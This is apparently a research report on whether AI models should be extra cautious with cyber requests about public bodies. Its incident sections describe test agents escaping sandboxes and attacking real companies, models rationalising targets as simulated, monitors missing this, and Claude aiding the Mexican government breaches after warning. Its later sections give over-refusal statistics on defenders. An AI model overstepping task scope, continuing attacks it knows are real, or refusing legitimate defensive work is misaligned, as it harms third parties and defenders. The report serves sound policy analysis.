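The effect on policy depends on how much benefit is lost when the model refuses honest people. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a public body, that each honest person gains 1 unit from the model's help and each attacker does 100 units of damage. If the developer could identify public targets perfectly and refused all 500 requests, it would prevent 1,000 units of damage and give up 490 units of benefit, for a net gain of 510. With the imperfect detector, refusing every flagged request prevents 900 units of damage and gives up 916 units of benefit, for a net loss of 16, even though the detector is right about most requests.

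Specificity matters so much because requests about other targets outnumber those about public bodies by 19 to 1. If specificity rose to 99%, the detector would wrongly flag only 95 requests about other targets, and refusing everyone it flagged would produce a net gain of 900 − 536 = 364 units. But if attackers hid their targets and the original detector caught only five of the ten, the rule would prevent 500 units of damage and cause 916 units of harm.

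A milder response can be worthwhile even when detection is much less accurate. If a flag led to an account review that did an honest user only a fiftieth of a unit of harm, the total harm to honest users would fall from 916 units to about 18. The review would then be worthwhile even if it stopped only one of the ten attackers. This favours using clues about the target to choose which accounts to review, rather than to refuse people outright.

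### Agents that left their test environments

An agent that acts on computer systems has the more basic problem of determining whether the system it has reached is part of its task. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests of the agents' hacking skills.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to their test. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse so that it could measure their full abilities. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its fuller account in August, quotes some of the agents' written reasoning. One agent recognised that it was attacking a third party, "potentially outside intended scope", but gave reaching its goal as a reason to continue. Another hesitated to do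 unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, then continued when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Some agents saw what the others were doing, called it unethical and refused to join in.

Those agents knew enough about the target to see the problem, and they reached opposite decisions.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models entered real companies' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models therefore had some reason to think that whatever they found was part of the exercise.

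In one incident, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional target and attacked the real one in four runs. In all four, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site. It had considered that this would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that its environment was simulated, partly because the computers showed the date as 2026. The software ran on 15 real systems, including one that belonged to a security company Claude didn't know existed. No check on Claude's intended target could have identified this victim beforehand.

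In the third incident, an internal research model worked out whose system it was attacking only after it had broken into a company's application. It noticed that the system had no connection with its task, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that this model, its newest, behaved best, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Both companies ran these tests without the safeguards that protect their public products. OpenAI later found that giving its models ChatGPT's normal instructions and tools could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The incidents therefore can't reliably indicate how often a public product would compromise infrastructure, but they are good evidence that an agent can misjudge where it is, or judge correctly and continue anyway.

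### Later tests of newer models

During a July 2026 test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a software project belonging to a real person who had no part in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the situation to test whether better information would have prevented the attempt.

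The researchers added statements to the model's notes indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. With about four of these statements, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models, all except Claude Opus 5.5, also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked separately, that an attack would do real harm.

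The researchers also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid reason they found, from any of the models, was for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training to complete tasks causes it, though they describe their evidence for this as indirect.

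They then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The low figures for Anthropic's newest models may overstate their improvement, because these models more often suspected that someone was testing their behaviour. Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

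Caldwell, Harley and colleagues tested a narrower kind of boundary in *ScopeBench* (2026). They gave agents 30 tasks in which the owner permitted some kinds of testing and prohibited others, and made each task impossible to finish without breaking the rules. In one, an agent was allowed to check whether an ordinary account could read a restricted help-desk ticket, but not to change who owned the ticket. Eight models kept to the rules in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs, depending on the model, and more capable models were not reliably better or worse. These rates probably understate how often agents would keep to the rules in ordinary work, where there is usually a permitted way to finish.

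In the ScopeBench tasks, the agent knew which site it was testing and had to work out which actions the owner had allowed. The benefits portal would present the same difficulty, since the county may be able to authorise tests of only some parts of it. An agent that recognised the portal as a public-sector system would still have to work out which parts it was allowed to test.

### Inspecting a target before acting

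Supporters of a target-sensitive policy can address many of these problems by adopting Jones and colleagues' proposal that an agent inspect a system before deciding whether to help. An agent that opened the benefits portal might find the county's name, see that the site handles claims and look for a policy that permits testing. It would no longer depend on a .gov ending to recognize a government site. Inspection could also prevent the mistakes with toy pages, because a bare page is unlikely to be a working public service.

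A model that only answers questions can't inspect the target. If a user pastes a few hundred lines of code from the portal, the model has no site to visit. In the file-transfer case, no model can identify the exploit's target by inspection before the user has chosen one.

An agent that inspects a site to identify its owner can also end up doing part of the work the inspection is meant to control. Opening a home page is an ordinary visit, but listing a site's components and looking for weak points is how a penetration test begins. In their tests on live sites, Jones and colleagues count refusing to do such work without authorisation as the safe response. Their proposal therefore needs a limit on how far an agent may look. A sensible limit would be to read only what any visitor can see. This is often enough to identify a county, but it seldom reveals whose records a contractor holds.

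The harder problem is how the agent interprets its findings. Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence about the software maintainer but interpreted it in a way that let it finish the task. Yet it often gave the right answer when the researchers asked it directly. This suggests giving the decision to a separate model that has no task to complete. OpenAI found that its automatic review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face incident. The separate model should examine the evidence itself, because it may accept the same bad reasons if it relies on the agent's explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour for this reason.

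A clear list of permitted systems can work better than asking an agent to infer them. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), using ten scenarios in which Astra had often gone beyond its task. After they added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to its instructions, Astra acted against outsiders in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50. Anthropic likewise thinks clearer instructions would probably have kept Claude off the internet in the company's own incidents.

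Such a list protects outsiders only if whoever writes it is honest, because models readily accept an official-sounding scope. A county can use one to keep an agent out of its neighbours' systems, but a thief can list the county's portal as in scope.

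## Attacks on public bodies that used AI, and whether extra caution would have helped

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker used Claude and GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal tax and voter records. Claude could identify the targets as public bodies, and it warned the user about malicious intent before complying. Because Claude had already flagged the danger, the case weakens the argument that a rule about public targets would have prevented the attack.

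### The Mexican breaches

The Israeli company Gambit Security uncovered the breaches and published its first findings in February 2026 and a technical report on 10 April. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the attacker asked Claude, in Spanish, to find weaknesses in government networks, write programs to exploit them and automate the theft. The attacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, including voter records, civil registry files, government employees' login details and documents linked to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the taxpayer figure must include companies, dead people or duplicates.

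Accounts differ on how many agencies the attacker entered. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, gives the early count of at least ten, including one financial institution. Thomson Reuters gives the later count of at least nine government institutions, including the tax authority. The later count is probably lower because it leaves out the financial institution. Gambit's first findings also covered only about a month of activity, while its later ones covered about seven weeks. The number of people involved is less clear. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* refers to a small group, while Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* (2026) attributes to Gambit the finding that one person ran everything.

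According to TechNadu's *Claude Code Weaponized in Mexican Government Cyberattack*, the attacker sent Claude Code more than 1,000 prompts and passed the stolen data to GPT-4.1 for analysis. The attack exploited at least 20 security flaws. Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* reports that Claude warned the attacker during a conversation about the Mexican government but eventually ran thousands of commands on government networks. Claude stopped refusing even though an agent inside an agency's network has plenty of evidence of whose network it is.

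One target was a city's water and drainage utility. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach* quotes findings from Dragos, the industrial security company that investigated that part of the attack. Claude worked out for itself that the computers controlling the utility's equipment mattered to critical infrastructure. It then assessed their value as a target and looked for a way to reach them. Recognising their importance made Claude more useful to the attacker, because it drew attention to the systems that most needed protection.

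Gambit's researchers learned of the campaign from material they recovered from the attacker's servers. Anthropic then investigated their claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, but by then the attacker already had the data. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* reports that Anthropic also said Claude Opus 4.6, its newest model at the time, had tools to disrupt this kind of misuse.

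The bans may not have stopped the attacker for long. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, discusses Gambit's case alongside a June 2026 campaign and describes attackers using several models, including Claude and GPT-4.1. If the same people were behind both, they had resumed their attacks within about four months.

### Extortion and espionage in 2025

Anthropic had disclosed two comparable cases the year before. In one, an extortionist used Claude against 17 organisations in a single month. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Reports Real-World Criminal Use of Claude, Tightens Safeguards*, the victims were in healthcare, government and religion, and Claude helped decide how to enter systems and which data to steal. Claude also drafted ransom demands, some above $500,000, designed to put psychological pressure on the victims, so it almost certainly knew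 who they were.

A rule about public bodies would have covered only some of those victims. It would have given no extra protection to a religious charity or a private clinic, even though the same person was attacking them in the same way during the same month.

The other case was GTG-1002, a state-linked espionage campaign against about 30 targets. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the attackers broke into government and critical infrastructure systems in several countries. People set the overall direction and ordered the final extraction of data. In between, Claude scanned for exposed services, exploited a flaw in a web server, collected keys and moved through a victim's cloud systems, deciding for itself what to try next.

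Anthropic gives each attacker a risk score from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 scored 100, but it used 30 catalogued attack techniques, fewer than some attackers that Anthropic rated low-risk. It was unusual in how it had set Claude up to link one step of the attack to the next. Very little evidence of that setup is available to a model judging a single request, whether or not the request names a ministry.

Anthropic closed the accounts in both cases once it had found the operations.

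### What the 2026 threat reports add

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though they say better detection may explain part of the rise. They classified the accounts by technique and risk rather than by victim, so the study doesn't show what share attacked governments. Their risk score covers the attacker's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential consequences, with no separate factor for whether the target is publicly owned.

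Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes the cyber operations of six groups or individuals.

| Who used Claude | Main targets | Government agencies among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Ministries, embassies and drone makers, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Yes |
| Chinese-speaking group, probably in Changsha | About 50 organisations in many sectors | Yes |
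| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion gang | Software companies, an airline, an energy company | None named |
| French-speaking activist | Political parties, media and think tanks | None named |
| Russian-speaking extortionist | Hotel booking and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies | None named |
| Sellers of fake Claude access | People looking for a discount | None named |

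Two of the six cases involved attacks on government agencies, but Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they can't show what share of all misuse targets governments.

The two government cases show which parts of an attack reveal its target. The Russian group scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government's technology authority. A target-sensitive policy could have applied to both. But the group also had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. A neutral policy would refuse that task, which looks the same whether the next victim is a ministry or a private business.

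The Changsha group had Claude look for unknown flaws in network and security devices, testing its exploits on copies in the group's lab. One of the group's automated workflows identified more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. In separate work, the group tried to exploit the same kinds of device at several government organisations. A model that became cautious only when a request named a government could have helped with all of the device research before then.

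Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and points out that their safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful work. This is only weak evidence for blocking dangerous capabilities regardless of who the victim is, because Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview so tightly that criminals had little chance to misuse it.

Google reported in 2026 that it had caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google believed that the attacker had developed the exploit with AI and planned to use it widely, and that its discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attack. Like the request for a file-transfer exploit, a request for this code need not have mentioned a government.

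OpenAI's latest case studies, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), cover a Russian and an Iranian campaign that spread political messages through invented journalists and a sham think tank. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), is more relevant to attacks on public bodies. In it, OpenAI observed that attackers combine AI with ordinary tools and may use different companies' models at different stages. The Mexican attacker did so, which means that even if Claude had refused every malicious request, GPT-4.1 would still have been available for some of the work.

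### One answer or the whole account

A developer can try to stop an attack by blocking individual answers or by monitoring an account's activity over time. Blocking is faster. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the intruders went from first access to bulk theft within hours, so a reviewer checking the account the next morning would have been too late.

Blocking is weak against someone who keeps trying. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability s, and that each attempt is independent of the last. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

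1 − sⁿ.

The table gives the result for three invented refusal rates.

| Refusal rate | 3 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 3% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.3% | 10% | 63% |

If extra caution raised the refusal rate for public targets from 99% to 99.9%, an attacker's chance of getting at least one request through in 100 attempts would fall from 63% to 10%, but 1,000 attempts would bring it back to 63%. Closing the account after three attempts would hold the chance to 3%, even with the refusal rate still at 99%. An attacker who opened ten accounts and made three attempts on each would have a 26% chance.

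Attackers learn from each refusal, so real attempts aren't independent and persistence is more effective than the table suggests. But a break-in takes many steps, so one bad answer seldom gives an attacker everything. The Mexican attack needed thousands of commands, and the damage came from Claude continuing to cooperate after its first warning.

Counting every refusal as a strike would be a mistake. An honest defender whose prompts contain words such as "exploit" would get a third refusal after about ten prompts, at the rate *Defensive Refusal Bias* found. A strike should require something much rarer among honest users, such as a stated plan to steal records.

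Account monitoring can rely on weaker signs because it can combine more of them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes looking at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges. Guru and colleagues found that the best single sign of a high-risk attacker was using Claude to move from machine to machine inside a network, which only 54 of the 832 accounts did. A system administrator might make any one of those requests innocently, but a record of earlier attempts to disable security software makes an innocent explanation less likely.

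Monitoring depends on the account belonging to the person using it. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign using only stolen API keys, codes that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. The activist's requests were mixed in with the owners' own. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Cancelling a stolen key also cuts off an innocent customer, and the thief may have other keys.

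Developers can also miss an operation until someone outside the company finds it. Gambit found the one in Mexico, and Anthropic began investigating a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner mercenary group. The operator had forged documents from the country's gendarmerie and defence ministry.

Neither method reliably stops a determined user. The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* describes covert tests in 2026 in which testers asked four chatbots for help with attacks, including two on the electrical grid. The requests triggered safeguards on all four, including account suspensions, but every chatbot later gave usable information.

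Some attacks are easier for the victim to notice than for the developer. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the hackers' tools favored speed over stealth and left obvious traces. A bank with staff watching its network might spot such an attack in progress, but a county with no security staff probably wouldn't, so the developer has more reason to act on what it can see when the target is a county like this.

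### What a rule for named public targets could add

In Mexico, Claude had already recognised the danger, so telling it to be more careful with governments would not have fixed its failure to keep refusing. Similarly, the agents in the previous section recognised that a system belonged to a real company and attacked it anyway.

Supporters of extra caution can reasonably reply that a rule can specify what happens after a model recognises a danger. If a user asks for help breaking into a named public body and the model sees signs of malice, the developer's systems could end the session, stop the account from starting another and alert staff. In Mexico, both the target and the signs of malice were apparent early on. An alert at that stage might have let Anthropic close the account and contact the tax authority while much of the data was still safe.

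Developers already have some of the tools for this. Anthropic can slow or close accounts, and Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) notes that OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end chats that fixate on violence. A similar measure against break-ins would need to apply to the whole account, because an attacker can open a new chat in seconds.

The rule would also be harder to evade in an attack like the Mexican one than in a request for an exploit, which need not name a victim. An agent working inside a tax authority's network has to read files and machine names that can show whose network it is. The attacker could still lie about having permission, so the rule would work best when the user had already revealed a harmful purpose.

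However, this rule depends mainly on evidence of malice and little on whether the target is publicly owned. A request to rob a payroll firm can contain the same evidence as one to rob the tax authority. If a developer can reliably block such requests against the tax authority, it has no good reason not to block them against the payroll firm. Applying the rule to every victim would also have covered all 17 organisations in the extortion case.

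The target matters more once an alert has reached the staff. Reviewers can't read everything at once, so they should review a threat to a register covering a whole population before a threat to a shoe shop's customer list. They would rank alerts by expected damage, so a large private hospital would also be near the top. Knowing the target's name also lets the developer warn it. A county that isn't watching its own network may first learn from the developer's call that somebody is inside its benefits portal.

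## What extra caution costs defenders, auditors and civic technologists

An AI developer can warn a county about an attack on its benefits portal only after noticing the attack. The county would be better off if someone friendly found the flaw first. That person might be an employee, a hired tester or a member of the public working in their spare time, and a model that applies extra caution whenever a request mentions a public body will apply it to all of them.

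### Who asks about public systems

Agency staff and contractors run the systems, so they ask for help with ordinary work such as reading server logs, replacing old code and checking that a patch has worked. Auditors test whether an agency's controls hold, so they have to ask how someone might get round them. Outside researchers look for flaws in systems they neither run nor own, sometimes for a reward.

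Journalists can need the same technical help. In 2023 Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch investigative newsroom, and the magazine WIRED examined a program that Rotterdam had used to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The reporters obtained the program and the data behind it, changed the characteristics of imaginary claimants, and found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise the risk score. A reporter repeating the exercise in another city would ask an AI model which answers raise or lower a claimant's score, and a fraudster might ask the same question.

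Accessibility testers inspect a page's code to check, for example, whether a blind person's screen reader can read a form. Early in 2021 WebAIM, a non-profit at Utah State University, found barriers on nearly all of the 94 web pages about COVID-19 vaccines that it checked. A news organisation had gathered the pages from all fifty states and the District of Columbia. They included registration forms, at a time when registering was often the only way to get a vaccine.

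Volunteers also collect records that governments publish in awkward forms. Volunteers for City Scrapers, a project that began in Chicago, write small programs that copy the dates, places and agendas of public meetings from the websites of local public bodies into one searchable list. Each program does on a small scale what the contract download script does for a ministry.

### What the law allows strangers to do

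In September 2020 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which gave civilian federal agencies 180 days to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. Each agency also had to promise not to pursue legal action against anyone who made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. Within two years, the policies had to cover every system that the public could reach over the internet.

The directive bars agencies from restricting testing to American citizens or people they have vetted, and from requiring anyone who reports a flaw to give a name. An anonymous researcher abroad can therefore fail an AI company's identity check even though the federal agency that a target-sensitive policy is meant to protect has given them permission to test its website.

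The directive doesn't apply to states, counties or cities, so outsiders may test a county's benefits portal only if the county has invited them.

In 2016 the Pentagon invited outsiders to look for flaws in its public websites, in a trial bug bounty called Hack the Pentagon. More than 1,400 people registered, and they found 138 valid flaws in under a month. The trial cost about $150,000, roughly half of it in rewards. Ash Carter, then defence secretary, estimated that hiring a firm for the same work would have cost more than $1 million. The Pentagon screened the participants and kept them away from sensitive systems, but it still decided that letting outsiders look was safer, even though it owns some of the world's most attractive targets.

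Since May 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, the research must aim solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, the researcher must try to avoid harming anyone, and the findings must mainly serve to improve security. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner doesn't qualify. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so a researcher can still face state charges or a lawsuit.

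A model can't confirm that someone is acting in good faith, but refusing everyone who lacks a contract with the system's owner is a stricter test than federal prosecutors apply.

### Lawful work that officials treated as crime

In October 2021 Josh Renaud, a reporter at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, found that a Missouri website for looking up teachers' qualifications exposed their Social Security numbers. The site sent the numbers to every visitor's browser in the page's source code, and reading them took only simple decoding. The newspaper told the state's education department and held the story until the department had taken the tool down. The governor, Mike Parson, then called the reporter a hacker and asked for a criminal investigation. The county prosecutor declined to bring charges the following February.

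If Renaud had asked a model for help, the request would have mentioned a state government website, Social Security numbers and a string of text to decode. It would have looked like identity theft to a model that judges requests by resemblance. A refusal would not have protected the teachers, because their numbers were already on the open web.

In the other case, Iowa's court administration had signed a contract with the security company Coalfire to test its security, including that of its buildings. In September 2019 two Coalfire testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County courthouse at night. They set off an alarm, waited for the police and showed a letter of authorisation, which deputies checked by telephone. The sheriff arrested them anyway, saying that the building belonged to the county and the state had no right to let them in.

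Prosecutors charged both men with burglary, then reduced the charge to trespass and dropped it in January 2020. Court officials said they had not expected the test to involve breaking into a building. In January 2026 the county agreed to pay the men $600,000 to settle their lawsuit.

In Iowa, a sheriff who had the testers' letter, the testers themselves and a telephone still wrongly refused to believe them, and two people spent the night in jail. A model has far less to go on when it must decide whether a county or its contractor can authorise a test of a benefits portal. Some mistakes are unavoidable, so it matters how much harm each kind does. A model's mistaken refusal does far less harm than the sheriff's, but it can happen thousands of times a day.

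### How often models refuse defenders

The best evidence of how often this happens is *Defensive Refusal Bias*, a March 2026 paper by Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI. The paper studies 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems while professionals attack them. All the prompts came from defenders, so every refusal was a mistake.

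| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| System hardening (closing off ways in) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without one | 11.6% |

System hardening is about as purely defensive as security work gets, and it had the highest refusal rate.

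Students who said they were on the defending team, or that the contest was authorised, got more refusals than those who didn't. They may have explained themselves more often when asking for something risky, so the researchers also resubmitted prompts with the explanations removed. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance, because a model may answer a request on the second attempt after refusing it on the first. But the result fits the researchers' suggestion that models have learned to associate claims of permission with people trying to trick them.

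The paper's most dramatic figure is a 50% refusal rate among prompts that contained both an attack word such as "payload" and a statement of authorisation. It deserves less weight because, judging by the paper's other percentages, only about ten prompts had both.

The researchers counted refusals with a program that searched the answers for phrases such as "I can't help". Three of them also read 200 answers and judged 35% to be refusals, while the program had counted 50% of the same answers. They therefore call their published rates upper bounds. That may be too cautious, because the program flagged only 12.2% of all the answers, so the sample probably contained far more apparent refusals than usual.

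The program and the readers agreed on 80% of the sample. The program was right about 65 of the 100 answers it flagged and missed 5 refusals among the other 100. Applying those rates to the whole study would give 189 real refusals among the 291 answers it flagged and 105 among the 2,099 it didn't, for a corrected total of 294, or 12.3% of all answers. The false flags and missed refusals almost cancel out, but an estimate that depends on five missed refusals could easily be wrong by several percentage points.

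Two of the study's limits matter more for the argument about public targets. The three models date from 2024, and developers have replaced them several times since. The study also didn't vary the target, so it can't show whether a model treats a county's server differently from a shop's.

The study offers a clue about how a target-sensitive policy might spread to legitimate requests if a developer built it into training. The researchers trained one classifier to predict refusals from a prompt's overall meaning and another to predict them from attack words and statements of authorisation alone. Given one refused prompt and one answered prompt, the first classifier would pick out the refused one about 83% of the time and the second about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were reacting to a general resemblance to harmful requests. A model trained to refuse attacks on ministries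 might therefore also refuse an auditor who asks about a ministry.

### Newer figures

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) tested defences that developers can add to a model, using general prompts rather than security work. Its over-refusal tests used only safe prompts, some of which looked risky. On the risky-looking ones, one defence made a version of Google's open model Gemma refuse more than half outright. Results varied greatly with the combination of model and defence, and fixed rules were the most likely to block harmless requests. A filter that searched for the names of public bodies would also be a fixed rule.

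The most relevant figures for current models are OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra. It refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors, but with standard safeguards it completed only 2.4% of defenders' requests for proof-of-concept exploits.

OpenAI restricts that work on purpose, and a defender who can't get an exploit may still get help with a patch. The figures are compatible because a model can become easier to use for almost everyone while becoming much less useful to an unverified person who needs to prove that a flaw is real.

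### Practitioners' complaints

Many security professionals complained about refusals in 2026. These complaints can't establish how common the problem is, and some came from people who sell security services. But the best complaints show how a refusal affects a piece of work.

The most detailed account comes from Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's test agents broke into in July. When its staff asked commercial models to analyse large numbers of the intruder's commands, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face complains that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Using it on the company's own computers, they analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually have taken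 days. The switch also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face adds that its experience is no argument against safety measures on commercial models.

In *The safety penalty*, a post for Talos, the security research group at the networking company Cisco, Bianco (2026) draws the harsher conclusion that every refusal sends an analyst back to doing the work by hand while the attacker carries on. Hugging Face could change models quickly because hosting them is its business. Most organisations can't, especially a county with no security staff. Bianco advises security teams to record how often their models refuse and to keep a less restricted model ready.

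Part of Bianco's complaint is that attackers don't face this problem, since they can pick a model that never refuses. Some attackers do, but the attacker in Mexico and the extortionists described in the previous section used Claude when other models were available, so refusals by commercial models must still hinder some attackers.

Smaller complaints concern everyday work. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes an engineer asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in their own product. Claude found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped it. The engineer objects to handing over a passport and waiting several working days for permission to protect a service they already control. Helton, whose question about git hooks triggered a block in April, got verified access a few days after applying.

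InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a report from a Ukrainian technology site, says that even verified users can get a full answer to a request one day and a shortened answer or a refusal on another. It also explains that testers care so much about exploits because it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it, according to Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group. A suspected flaw may be unreachable or depend on a rare configuration. An agency with two technicians and a list of forty possible flaws saves weeks if it knows which three are real.

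### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

A prominent dispute in 2026 about restricting defenders began with Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* that by 10 June security researchers were complaining that the model's safeguards were too strict. On 12 June, the US government decided that the safeguards weren't strict enough.

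The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a closely related model with fewer safeguards. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, quotes Peter Swire, a former adviser to two presidents, who thinks the government wanted a complete shutdown all along.

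Officials worried that Chinese users might get hold of the models, and that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, as Amazon had reported a way to do. Anthropic gave the outside research to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had helped set up Hack the Pentagon, and she read it. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the researchers had asked Fable 5 to review code with known flaws. It refused at first, but through a slow manual process they got it to produce scripts for testing whether a patch worked. Moussouris argued that this was ordinary defensive work and not a bypass.

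The government and Moussouris were both describing scripts that check whether a patch has closed a flaw. Such a script also reveals unpatched machines, and with more work it might become an attack. The government focused on what a hostile state might do with these scripts, while Moussouris focused on the people who write them every day.

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter calling for the government to lift the restrictions. Its organiser, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, complained in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive research. The signatories also said that other models, some of them Chinese, could do the same things. They have an interest in keeping good tools, and Moussouris was relying on material from Anthropic, but anybody can check their claim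 about other models.

Mozilla's use of an earlier Mythos model is also evidence of what defenders stood to lose. The company, which makes the Firefox browser, used the model to find 271 flaws and fixed them all in a single release. Those fixes benefit everyone who uses Firefox, including town hall staff.

The government first let a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, as Fortune (2026) reported, and lifted all the controls on 30 June. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards. When Fable 5 returned, it passed some routine coding and debugging to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to RANE (2026). The settlement therefore also burdened programmers with no interest in hacking.

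The government in this dispute restricted a capability and a class of users, and nobody proposed special protection for public bodies. But the government faced the same trade-off as a developer with a red list. The dispute shows how a restriction aimed at a few foreign attackers can leave a water utility's own engineers without the tool.

### Who loses most from a refusal

Refusals hinder independent researchers more than large firms. If a model declines to look for flaws in a government benefits portal, a large testing firm can apply for verified access, use a different model or give the job to an expert. A researcher who tests the portal alone in the evenings has fewer alternatives and will probably give up.

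Checking whether a city's website is accessible needs nobody's permission, and an AI model that refused to help would hurt people who are already at a disadvantage. The city's legal department can hire consultants to review the site, but a blind resident who can't submit a form may have only a chatbot to explain what is wrong with the page and how to describe the problem to the city.

A residents' group that wants to know why the same builder keeps winning public contracts has no programmers to write a script that downloads the contract records. If extra caution makes AI models less likely to help when a request mentions a "ministry", the group won't get those records. A national newspaper would hardly be affected, because its own programmers can write the script in an afternoon.

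Poorly staffed agencies also lose more from extra caution. Suppose ten outsiders examine a portal, each with an independent one-in-five chance of spotting a serious flaw. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If refusals discourage five of them from looking, the chance that the flaw is missed rises to 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

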